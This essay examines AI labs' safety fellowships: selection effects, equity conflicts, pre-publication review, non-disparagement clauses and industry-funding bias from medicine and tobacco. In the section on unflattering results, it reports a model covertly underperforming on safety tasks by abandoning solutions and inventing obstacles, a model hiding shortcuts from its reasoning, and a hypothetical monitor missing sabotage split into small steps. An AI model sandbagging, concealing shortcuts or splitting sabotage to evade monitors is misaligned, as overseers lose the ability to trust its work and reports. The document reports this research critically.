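Apart from formal limits on what they may publish, lab staff can face informal ones. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* gives the example of a lab employee who thinks that PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, is doing good work but would "struggle to publicly support it". Ilse, the physicist with a university post starting in the autumn, would risk little by publishing a criticism of her lab. Another fellow with the same opinions but no post lined up might well say nothing, and anyone reading their published work would think the two disagreed.

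### A worked example of selection

Self-selection alone can greatly change the mix of views among applicants. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people interested in AI safety research favour halting the development of frontier AI, and that 10% of those 300 apply to a lab's fellowship, compared with 30% of the other 700. The lab then receives 30 applications from people who favour a halt and 210 from people who don't. Only 12.5% of applicants favour a halt, compared with 30% of the original group.

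Now suppose the lab is fair and admits 20% of each group, which gives 6 fellows who favour a halt and 42 who don't. It then hires 40% of the fellows in each group, or on average 2.4 who favour a halt and 16.8 who don't. People who favour a halt still make up 12.5% of hires, because the lab admits and hires both groups at the same rates.

Fellows' own choices could further lower the share of hires who favour a halt. Suppose the lab makes offers to both groups at the same rate, but half of the people who favour a halt turn theirs down. Only 20% of those fellows then take a job, an average of 1.2 of the 18 hires, or about 7%. The lab has not rejected anybody for their views, and an investigator would find no bias in its admissions or offers. Studies of industry funding in other fields describe a similar mechanism, in which companies change a field by choosing among researchers rather than by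 changing the researchers themselves.

The field narrows less than the lab does, because people who favour a halt can train elsewhere. If other programmes took another 48 people, and 30% of them favoured a halt, about 21% of all 96 newcomers would favour one. The larger the lab's share of training places, the closer that figure would be to the lab's 12.5%. A lab can therefore narrow the field by running a big programme, even if its admissions are fair.

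The true application rates could be quite different from 10% and 30%. Anthropic's leaders talk a lot about catastrophe, which may attract some people whom a more optimistic company would put off.

### Do labs change what their staff believe?

Joe Rogero thinks the labs also change people after they arrive. Several promising software engineers have asked him whether they should work at a frontier lab, and he always tells them no, partly because he expects the labs to assimilate them.

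He argues that the pressure on labs to make more capable models can distort everything their employees think, do and say, and he cites Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, who noticed this first-hand. The pressure also affects which safety research does well inside a company, because so much safety research improves the product. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was a breakthrough in making chatbots that people would pay for. A newcomer may refuse to work on capabilities and still spend years on safety work that mainly helps the lab build its next model, or gives it an excuse to build it.

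Rogero also responds to people who hope to do good from inside a lab. He expects labs to reserve important information for senior staff, so people who plan to blow the whistle in an emergency will probably be too junior to see it. They can also usually blow the whistle only once, so they will be tempted to wait for a clearer case until it is too late. Newcomers who hope to steer the company would first have to gain influence in an organisation whose priorities are already set, without adopting those priorities themselves.

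Much of this could be true even if nobody's opinions changed, since a researcher can keep every doubt and still do work that speeds up the next release. The claim that opinions do change has less support, mainly Ngo's testimony and plausible reasoning about incentives. Ellen briefly makes the same claim, writing that long hours at a for-profit company, surrounded by people on the same kind of pay, are bad for a researcher's judgement about safety.

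*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that people should expect their views to drift towards the middle of whatever group they talk to every day, unless they are very sure of those views and extremely good at arguing for them. The typical lab employee may be less frightened of future systems than a newcomer who cares about safety, so the newcomer will probably become less frightened too. The post treats this as mostly bad but allows that the people at the lab may be right, in which case the newcomer has learned something.

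Researchers who join a lab can also shift its beliefs towards their own. One of Ellen's critics argued that beliefs within any organisation tend to converge, so a lab with some staff who argue persuasively that AI could kill everyone will take the danger more seriously than a lab with none. On this view, telling worried people to stay away leaves the labs staffed by people who aren't worried.

Rogero's critics accused him of selective fatalism. One argued that if the labs have even a 20% chance of building a safe superintelligence, a person who raised that to 20.01% would have achieved something incredible. Another reader suspected that many people believe ordinary machine-learning methods will make AI safe because the belief lets them take "fun, high-pay, high-status jobs" without feeling guilty. The first critic had heard the same said of theorists at non-profits, who can avoid a fiercely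 competitive field and still have an enjoyable research job. Convenience probably affects what both groups believe, but the labs pay much more, which is some reason to worry more about the people there.

Neither side offered a survey, and a single survey of current staff would not settle the question. If lab researchers were more optimistic than others, Rogero could say that the labs had assimilated them. But the worked example gives the same result without anyone changing their mind, and lab staff might also be more optimistic because they are better informed.

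### Carlsmith's reasons for joining anyway

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith gives a careful account of these worries and explains at length why he decided to take a lab job. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, where he wrote about the risk that AI systems will seek power. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

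He thinks the technology that Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would let any of these companies keep trying to build it.

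His main reason for joining is that the work on Claude's character could matter a great deal and suits his background. He had also spent years writing about the labs from a distance and wanted to see how they really work. He thinks Anthropic is good for the world on balance, though he is less sure of this than he would like. Even if it isn't, he thinks someone can still do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. He supports restraining AI development but doesn't want to rely on that alone. He also points out that labs can help bring restraint about, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger.

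Carlsmith accepts that having so many safety researchers at one company is a real problem. He mentions groupthink, unhealthy competition for status, reluctance to speak out against Anthropic, and the danger of the field depending too much on a single organisation. He answers that his own opportunity there is notably better than the alternatives, and that beyond this he is "mostly just biting the bullet". Many other researchers could truthfully say the same. If each can do a little more good at Anthropic than elsewhere, they will all go there, and the field may be worse off than if half had stayed away.

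He also expects some effect on his own thinking, because he regards people as "quite epistemically permeable", meaning that they easily absorb the beliefs around them. He had some protection against this because, before he joined, he had worked out and published his views and agreed with Anthropic on what he could write. He also plans to stay in touch with people who see things differently and to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave.

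Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that he can stay independent at a lab don't apply well to most new fellows in lab-run programs. A 24-year-old on a first research placement has no published record of their earlier views, which would make any drift in those views hard to notice. They have also had little chance to save, and a fellow hoping for an offer is badly placed to negotiate.

One reader called Carlsmith's post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and thought he was straining to defend taking the job. Another replied that Carlsmith simply gave the objections less weight than the critic did. The second reading seems fairer, since someone who only wanted to excuse the decision could have written a shorter post with fewer objections. But a sincere person can also be biased in weighing reasons, and the argument that followed was largely about the bias Carlsmith had admitted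 to having from owning part of the company.

### Equity as a conflict of interest

Lab employees usually receive part of their pay as equity, meaning shares or options that become more valuable as the company does. A safety researcher with $2 million of equity might have to advise on whether to release a new model. If a long delay would reduce the company's value by a tenth, persuading the company to delay would cost the researcher $200,000.

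A commenter told Carlsmith that one of the most basic precautions in such a job is to make sure you won't lose huge sums if you conclude that a model is unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict is real and that refusing the equity would remove much of it. He said he would accept the equity for now anyway, because the money could go to good causes, support his family, and leave him free to choose later jobs or fund his own projects. He might give it up, he said, if his role changed.

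An Anthropic employee who holds equity could not remember ever thinking about the effect on their shares when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money. Another reader objected that people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee accepted this as a general point but took other influences more seriously, such as their social circle, a secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being in the know. Someone else recalled an earlier argument that having all your friends and colleagues believe something is probably worse for your judgement than owning shares. If so, making safety staff give up their equity would remove only the smaller of the two biases.

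One commenter suggested that equity may even make a warning more persuasive within a company, because the person giving it will lose money along with their colleagues. The commenter thought this would not work on the public, who cannot easily tell what is in the company's interest and often suspect that talk of extinction is advertising.

A lab could also replace its safety staff's equity with cash of equal value. They would then gain nothing directly from a rushed release, although they could still worry about their salaries. Asking them to give up equity without replacing it would be riskier, because it would be a large pay cut. Carlsmith pointed out that this could push good researchers who are only somewhat interested in safety into capabilities work.

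The form of the equity also matters. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that employees of Google DeepMind and Meta own publicly traded shares, which they can sell, whereas staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had only rare chances to sell theirs. Employees who cannot sell keep a financial stake in the company, sometimes even after they leave. Companies also tend to hand over equity gradually, which gives employees who begin to have doubts a reason to stay another year.

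Fellows receive a stipend, so their conflict of interest comes mainly from the job they may get later. Their mentors have one now, because the person who proposes a fellow's project and judges the results presumably owns part of the company the results are about. University supervisors have their own biases, but they don't usually own shares in the companies their students study.

### Staff who dissent and staff who leave

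Carlsmith's post is evidence that people can take a lab job and still publicly criticise the company itself, not only its models. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and it still contains the statement that Anthropic has "a serious chance" of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it. In a footnote, he also criticised the company's conduct, including its use of secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since abandoned.

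But he was an established writer, and he published the post before his first day at Anthropic. A better test would be the same criticism from someone whose reputation depended on the company, or from him after three years there.

Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. The ban would stop their employers from doing what they plan to do. A few signatures from such large companies show that open dissent is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. People may also have had reasons other than fear for not signing. When a reader asked Carlsmith why his name was missing, he answered that he wanted to think more about the condition on public support, and that he might still sign.

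Other people have learned from lab researchers and then gone to work outside the labs. Marius Hobbhahn was mentored by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic in MATS in the winter of 2022–23. He then co-founded Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and can publicly dispute a lab's safety claims about them. In MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the programme let the founders get to know and trust one another before committing to anything.

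His case shows that having a mentor from a lab doesn't always lead to a job at one. It is weaker evidence about lab-run fellowships, because MATS had no jobs at Anthropic to offer him and brought him together with people who had other mentors. According to MATS, around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. A comparable figure for Anthropic's fellows and a list of the organisations that hired those who went elsewhere would be useful.

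Departures from the labs also show that people can keep their own views after years of working there. In spring 2024 many employees who cared about safety, some of them very senior, left OpenAI because they no longer trusted its leaders to give safety enough priority. But their departure left a staff that was, on average, more comfortable with how OpenAI was run. When OpenAI's first safety fellows arrived in September 2026, their mentors were people who had stayed or joined since.

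## What happens to findings before they are published?

Outsiders know very little about what a lab may do to a fellow's paper before it comes out. Anthropic tells applicants that it wants fellows to produce public work, but on its programme page it doesn't mention company review, confidentiality or who owns the results. OpenAI expects a substantial piece of research from each fellow, but doesn't say in its announcement who, if anyone, has to approve the work. Fellows seem to have written little on the subject.

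A lab's silence about its publication rules is weak evidence of whether fellows can publish freely. The lab might not think to mention that fellows can publish whatever they like, or it might have strict rules that it prefers not to announce. Fellows probably have some kind of agreement with the lab, because few companies would spend about $125,000 on someone's pay and computing without one. But people who read a fellow's paper can't tell what the fellow agreed to.

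### What the labs disclose about fellows' terms

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) required applicants to be at least 18 and did not oblige OpenAI to pay or credit them for submitting a proposal. For the Safety Fellowship, OpenAI refers people to the application form for details of eligibility, pay and benefits. Constellation, which hosts the fellows in Berkeley, has public terms under which it claims no ownership of materials people submit to it, such as applications, but takes a broad licence to use them. Those terms cover the use of its website, not fellows' research, so an applicant can't learn from them who would own a paper written during the fellowship.

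Anthropic's fellows aren't its employees, so the rules for employees don't automatically apply to them, though their agreements could contain similar rules. Fellows might also lack the legal protection that employees have when they report a danger. For the pilot, Anthropic limited every project to public APIs and open-source models. That weakens the case for strict review, because experiments on such models reveal few company secrets. A fellow could still learn secrets from weekly meetings with staff or visits to the office.

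Anthropic would find it hard to suppress some fellows' results if it wanted to, because some of the programme's mentors work elsewhere. One of them, Owain Evans, supervised the study of subliminal learning with Sam Marks of Anthropic, so to stop that paper, Anthropic would have had to persuade someone it didn't employ. But most mentors are Anthropic employees. If a mentor is a co-author and the lab reviews what its employees publish, the fellow's paper may go through the same review, whatever the fellow has signed. A lab's rules for employees therefore matter to fellows, though they don't prove how the lab treats fellows.

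### OpenAI's review of its employees' work

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer in late 2025 that the company had an "enormous apparatus" for reviewing research, in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and few were about whether it was right. A former researcher, possibly the same person, said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

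This account comes from one anonymous person, or at most two. The former employee feared professional retaliation, which is a good reason for anonymity, but readers can't check which team he was on or whether his experience was typical. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and gave his name, remembered being "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure. Both accounts may be accurate. Transformer dates the tightening at OpenAI and DeepMind to around 2022, and Hilton thought staying insulated had probably become harder.

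Miles Brundage is a better witness because he spoke openly and knew the system well. He led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until October 2024 and left partly because the constraints on publishing had "become too much". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he said OpenAI was so prominent, and people reviewed its work from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on everything he cared about. In his farewell post, he also accepted that some limits on publishing are reasonable in a company and said he had helped write OpenAI's.

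The most specific dispute concerns OpenAI's economic research. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing findings on AI's economic harms, such as the jobs it might replace. At least two employees had left the economic research team partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was in danger of becoming the company's advocacy arm. He went to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Gizmodo adds that the team's head, Ronnie Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control.

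OpenAI replied that it had widened its economic research and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, had told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as a company putting AI into the world it also had to build solutions. That is a reasonable view of a company's job, but it is less reassuring as a rule for when to publish, because a finding about lost jobs might have to wait until the company had something positive to publish with it.

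OpenAI did publish on the subject a few months later. Morningstar reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's economists had put 18% of US jobs at relatively higher risk of elimination in the near term, and thought that even these were more likely to change or expand than to disappear. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against overstating immediate disruption and against understating the long-run effects. So OpenAI had not banned the topic, but publishing such a mild conclusion doesn't rebut the complaint, which was about harsher findings. The mild conclusion may simply be what the economists believed.

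A lab can also put pressure on people whose work it has no right to review. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had "laid into" board member Helen Toner over a safety paper she had co-written that implicitly criticised the company. She was not an employee, and the paper came out anyway. Most fellows would have more to lose than a board member if they annoyed the chief executive.

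### Google from 2020 to the six-month embargo

Google's best-known dispute over company review began in late 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models. Google asked her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for doing so, and Google announced it had accepted her resignation, though she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and was submitted for review too late. The paper appeared in 2021. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) summarizes an article titled "Google showed us the danger of letting corporations lead AI research".

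Google promised in 2021 to improve its review procedures, but competition soon gave it another reason to hold papers back. After ChatGPT's success, Dean told Google's researchers to hold off on sharing their work, according to a Washington Post report discussed by Slashdot (2023).

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former DeepMind research scientists who described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces much of the account. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and two people said that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made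 its Gemini models look bad beside others.

Seven people are much better evidence than one, but they were also anonymous, and only three of them supported the point about unflattering results. Those three had all left, so they may have had grievances, or may just have felt freer to talk. Their account also mixes two motives that outsiders would want to separate, protecting a commercial advantage and hiding poor results. Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave its rivals the basis of a huge industry, and a company can reasonably decide not to do that again. Hiding a poor test result for Gemini is harder to defend, since customers need it to choose a product.

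DeepMind also seems to have held back some results that would have hurt a rival. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, these included work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that cared only about beating OpenAI would have published that work. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel or to keep attackers from using the weaknesses, but either way, readers learned less about both companies' models.

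In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian AI company, doubts that DeepMind would now so readily release something as valuable as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. She worries mainly about lost inventions, but for safety research even a delay can matter. A six-month wait is longer than Anthropic's fellowship, so a newcomer whose paper was held that long would be looking for the next job before it was published. The delay could also affect newcomers whom DeepMind's staff mentor through MATS, if a paper they write together counts as strategic.

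### Agreements not to criticise the company

Company review covers particular papers and posts, but a non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise the company at all, sometimes for life. From at least 2019, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign one, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The public learned of this in May 2024 because Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign and gave the details to Kelsey Piper of Vox. OpenAI then dropped the practice, released most former employees from their agreements and said it would not take back their equity. Anthropic has also abandoned such agreements.

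The dispute at Google DeepMind is ongoing. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) describes staff challenging a lifelong clause in their contracts that many had to sign to get the job. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, summarises the Washington Post's reporting, in which two employees described an internal discussion of the clause that drew dozens of their colleagues, some of whom compared it to Orwell's *1984*.

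Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has already changed new employees' contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind: contracts ban criticism for life* (2026). The protesters want it to change the old contracts too. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, Breese (2026) partly credits Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, with Google's change of position on former staff. Her dispute with Google was about its cloud-computing contract with Israel rather than AI safety, but a clause against criticism covers both.

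It is unclear whether Google could enforce the old clause. British law voids any agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which is roughly a report of wrongdoing or danger to a suitable recipient. That definition excludes much useful criticism, such as the opinion that a company's safety research isn't very good. A clause can also discourage people from speaking even if nobody goes to court. One employee told the Post that even if the company couldn't enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

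All these agreements bound employees. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions a similar promise in its public material for fellows. Such a promise would do a great deal of harm, because fellows who left to work at a university or a regulator could not speak freely about the lab they knew best.

### Good reasons for holding something back

Some company review is clearly justified. A paper may contain details that would help someone steal a model's weights or make a weapon. It may quote users' private conversations with a chatbot, or reveal a training method that the company spent heavily to develop. A good reviewer will also catch mistakes.

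A company can give these reasons when it is really protecting its reputation. One test is to ask whether the reviewer would still object if the study contained the same details but its results favoured the company. A paper that describes a secret training method reveals it whether the method worked or failed, so a reviewer concerned about trade secrets would object in both cases, while a reviewer concerned about how the result looks would object only when it was unfavourable.

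Suppose Ilse, the physicist on a lab's fellowship, finds that the lab's monitor misses 30% of sabotage attempts when an AI agent splits them into small steps. The reviewer asks her to leave out the exact prompts for 60 days while engineers fix the fault. That request passes the test, because the prompts would be just as dangerous in a paper reporting that the monitor caught 95% of attempts. It also concerns a particular passage and has an end date. Then the reviewer asks her to move the 30% figure from the abstract to an appendix. This request fails the test, because nobody would ask her to do the same with the 95% figure.

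By the same test, DeepMind's six-month embargo looks mostly like protection of trade secrets, as long as it applies to strategic papers regardless of their findings. The reported reluctance to release poor results for Gemini fails the test, and so would most of the comments the former OpenAI employee described, if he described them fairly.

Outsiders can seldom use the test, because they see neither the reviewer's comments nor the first draft. Ilse can use it, although a fellow hoping for a job at the lab might not want a dispute. Some fellows' papers at least suggest that Anthropic doesn't apply the argument about dangerous information very broadly. It could have used that argument against SLEIGHT-Bench, which gives examples of monitors' blind spots, or against the work on flaws in blockchain programs, but both came out.

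### The arithmetic of suppression

Even fairly mild suppression can change what readers believe. Let u be the share of finished studies that are unfavourable to the company, and r the fraction of those that it releases. If it releases all the favourable ones, the share of published studies that are unfavourable is

ur / (ur + 1 − u)

If 40 of 100 finished studies are unfavourable, u is 0.4. If the company releases all the favourable studies but only three-quarters of the unfavourable ones, r is 0.75, and readers see 60 favourable studies and 30 unfavourable ones. The unfavourable share falls from 40% to 33%. It would fall to 25% if the company released half of the unfavourable studies, and to 14% if it released a quarter.

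A reader who knew r could correct for this. If p is the unfavourable share of published studies, the unfavourable share of all finished studies is p / (p + r(1 − p)). A published share of 33% therefore implies a true share of 40% if r is 0.75, but 50% if r is 0.5. Nobody outside a lab knows r, and the people inside may not have calculated it.

The formula doesn't account for softening, because it counts a study as released even if its worst result has been moved to an appendix. It also treats all unfavourable studies alike, but a company would have most reason to stop the most damaging ones. A fall of seven percentage points could therefore mean that the most important findings went unpublished.

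Projects that nobody starts can have a larger effect. The former OpenAI employee said that review affects which projects people take on, because they see little point in spending months on work they may not be able to publish. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas, 40 of which would lead to unfavourable results, and they drop half of those 40 because they expect trouble. They finish 20 unfavourable studies and 60 favourable ones. If the company again releases three-quarters of the unfavourable studies, readers see 15 unfavourable studies and 60 favourable ones, so 20% of the published studies are unfavourable.

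An inspector going through the company's files would find that 25% of finished studies were unfavourable, compared with 20% of published ones. That gap understates the loss, because the share would have been 40% if researchers had followed up every idea and published every result. The example exaggerates somewhat, since researchers can't predict their results this well and some of the projects they avoid would have favoured the company. Still, no check on finished papers can detect what was lost when researchers avoided a project. Newcomers are probably more likely than senior researchers to avoid projects that could produce unfavourable results, because a fellow with four months and one project can't risk having it blocked.

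### Unflattering results that labs do release

Labs sometimes publish embarrassing findings, as OpenAI did in November 2026 with *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or made up obstacles when helping with safety research. They gave the model matched coding tasks and told it that the work was for either safety or capabilities. It completed about 16% of the graded items under the capabilities label and about 10% under the safety label. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company admitted that it had not found the exact cause.

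This is awkward for OpenAI to publish because it casts doubt on the model, on the monitors meant to watch it, and on any plan to have AI models do the safety research. A communications department that was free to decide would surely have preferred to leave it out.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, from October 2026, discloses that the company accidentally penalised a model during one training run for what it wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model then discussed shortcuts openly much less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google used the example to explain why it doesn't normally penalise what models write in their reasoning, so the disclosure also makes its usual policy look wise. It is still useful to other developers, who could easily make the same mistake.

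Fellows have also published results that were probably unwelcome to labs hoping to hand over more of their safety research to AI. TASTE (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), one of the projects Anthropic lists, tested whether AI models can judge safety research. Given 92 pairs of proposals, the best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human judges and about 50% for guessing.

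These cases show that labs don't publish only good news. They are much weaker evidence about r, because they all come from published studies, and nobody has a list of the unpublished ones. A lab that released ten embarrassing findings could have held back one more or a hundred. The published findings are also mostly about how models behave, whereas the dispute over OpenAI's economic research was about what the company's products might do to other people's jobs. Labs also redact some of the evidence in outside assessments of their work, and there too readers have to take the reasons largely on trust.

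### What a publication rate of 65% can show

Anthropic's fellows have a publication rate of over 65%, but that figure doesn't show whether the lab is open about their findings or holds some back.

Many projects fail for ordinary reasons, such as an experiment that doesn't work, another group publishing first, or a fellow taking a job and never finishing the paper. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish, which could explain the whole fall from the earlier figure of over 80%, which Anthropic gave for its first cohort alone. If 150 earlier fellows had published at a rate of 80%, and 50 who had only just finished at a rate of 20%, the total would be 130 out of 200, or 65%, without any change in review. The figure also counts fellows, not projects, so a paper by four fellows counts four times.

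Two fellowship programmes can publish the same share of their studies but treat unfavourable findings very differently. Suppose each has 100 fellows who finish one study each, and 40 of the 100 studies are unfavourable to the lab. A programme that suppresses nothing might publish 26 of those 40 and 39 of the 60 favourable ones, so 40% of its 65 papers would be unfavourable. A programme that suppresses heavily might publish 10 of the 40 and 55 of the 60, which is also 65 papers, but only about 15% would be unfavourable. To tell the two programmes apart, an outsider would need to know which projects fellows had started and why some were never published.

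## What does industry funding do to research in other fields?

Nobody has measured whether a lab's money changes what AI safety fellows find. Medicine offers better evidence, because drug companies have paid for research for decades and their trials are similar enough to compare. A smaller, newer body of research covers technology companies. Critics of the labs draw on both, often with the tobacco industry in mind. However, most of this research is about studies and grants rather than programs that train people, such as fellowships.

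### How funding can change a field without corrupting anyone

In the late 1970s many heart specialists thought that a drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. They disagreed about how to test such drugs. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and the researchers around him counted patient deaths. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, counted irregular heartbeats, which gave an answer in days or weeks instead of years.

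*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how the drug companies chose academic partners such as Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept their funding published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. Counting heartbeats slowly became the normal method, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By then the drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

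Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with the companies, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies only had to choose among honest scientists who already disagreed, and didn't need to change any scientist's mind. They call this process industrial selection.

A sceptic could reply that the money must have influenced these researchers at least unconsciously. So Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 scientists whose judgement money cannot affect. The simulation works like this:

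1. Each scientist can give patients a drug or leave them untreated. On average, patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, so the right answer is not to use it.
2. In each round, a scientist tries whichever option looks better, usually on 50 to 100 patients, and then updates their beliefs using their own results and their neighbours'.
3. Scientists measure success in different ways, so the drug looks better in some hands than in others.
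4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer copies an existing scientist's method, and is more likely to copy someone who runs many trials.
5. A company funds every scientist whose method flatters the drug by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. The money pays for extra trials.

If scientist k runs E_k trials a round, the chance that a newcomer copies k's method is

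E_k / (the total number of trials run by all the scientists the newcomer could copy)

Suppose a newcomer copies one of 20 scientists, and each scientist's chance of being copied is proportional to the number of trials they run. If each runs 75 trials and four use methods that make the drug look better than it is, the newcomer has a 20% chance of copying one of those four. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each of the four, they run 700 of the 1,900 trials, and the chance rises to 37%. A newcomer who copies one of them also qualifies for company money and is more likely to train the next arrival.

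In the simulations, even modest company funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the right answer. This happened only if scientists' methods varied, because otherwise the company had nobody to choose between. Adding a public funder that rewarded the most productive scientists made the community even less likely to get the answer right, since the company's money had already made the scientists it favoured more productive. The public funder helped only when it ignored company-funded trials when awarding grants.

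The simulation generously assumes that the company knows exactly how much each method favors the drug and that scientists accept one another's results without question, although real scientists often argue about methods. The historical evidence is a single case, for which Holman and Bruner rely heavily on one book. The simulation and the case together show that industrial selection can happen and probably did once, but not how common it is.

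### Selective sharing and the tobacco companies

After researchers reported in 1953 that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to counter such findings with research of their own. The committee they set up sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers, even though the companies' own research had already linked smoking to disease.

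*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy. Scientists compare a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better, and share their results. Policymakers do no experiments, but each listens to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the results and passes on to the policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse. Every result is genuine, and the propagandist has no contact with the scientists. Yet in many runs the scientists correctly settled on the new treatment while the policymakers became almost certain it was inferior.

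The trick depends on flukes, which are common in small studies. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, a study of ten patients has about a 26% chance of recording fewer than five successes, which makes the treatment look worse than the old one. With 100 patients the chance is about 13%, and with 1,000 it is less than one in a thousand. Twenty scientists running ten-patient studies would give the propagandist about five misleading results per round. Policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to fool. But hiring more scientists often didn't help if policymakers still listened to the same number, because the new scientists also produced flukes.

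Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a company that runs its own studies and publishes only the ones it likes. Its best plan is to make each study as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, it could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the failures. Selective sharing is often better, though, because it is cheaper and harder to detect.

A company can mislead people even by funding good research on something else. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was right and important, but it was useful to tobacco companies because they wanted people to think about causes of lung cancer other than cigarettes.

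The policymakers in the model start out doubting the truth and never learn to discount the propagandist, so they are easier to fool than a careful official would be. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model can't prove what delayed tobacco regulation, but they think theirs makes the historians' explanation more credible, which seems fair.

### The measured effect in medicine

The best-known estimate of sponsorship bias comes from a Cochrane review of medical evidence, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, updated in 2017. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers included more than 8,000 trials.

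In Cochrane's review, sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. The review had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

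Sponsored studies did about as well as others on the standard checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment), so poor technique doesn't explain the difference. A reader who checked each study for the usual faults would miss whatever caused the bias.

The review's search ended in 2015, and Cochrane rated its evidence as moderate in quality on whether products worked and low on conclusions. A bigger limitation is that companies may sponsor trials of drugs that really are better. The same problem affects the more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, in which results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding.

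*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

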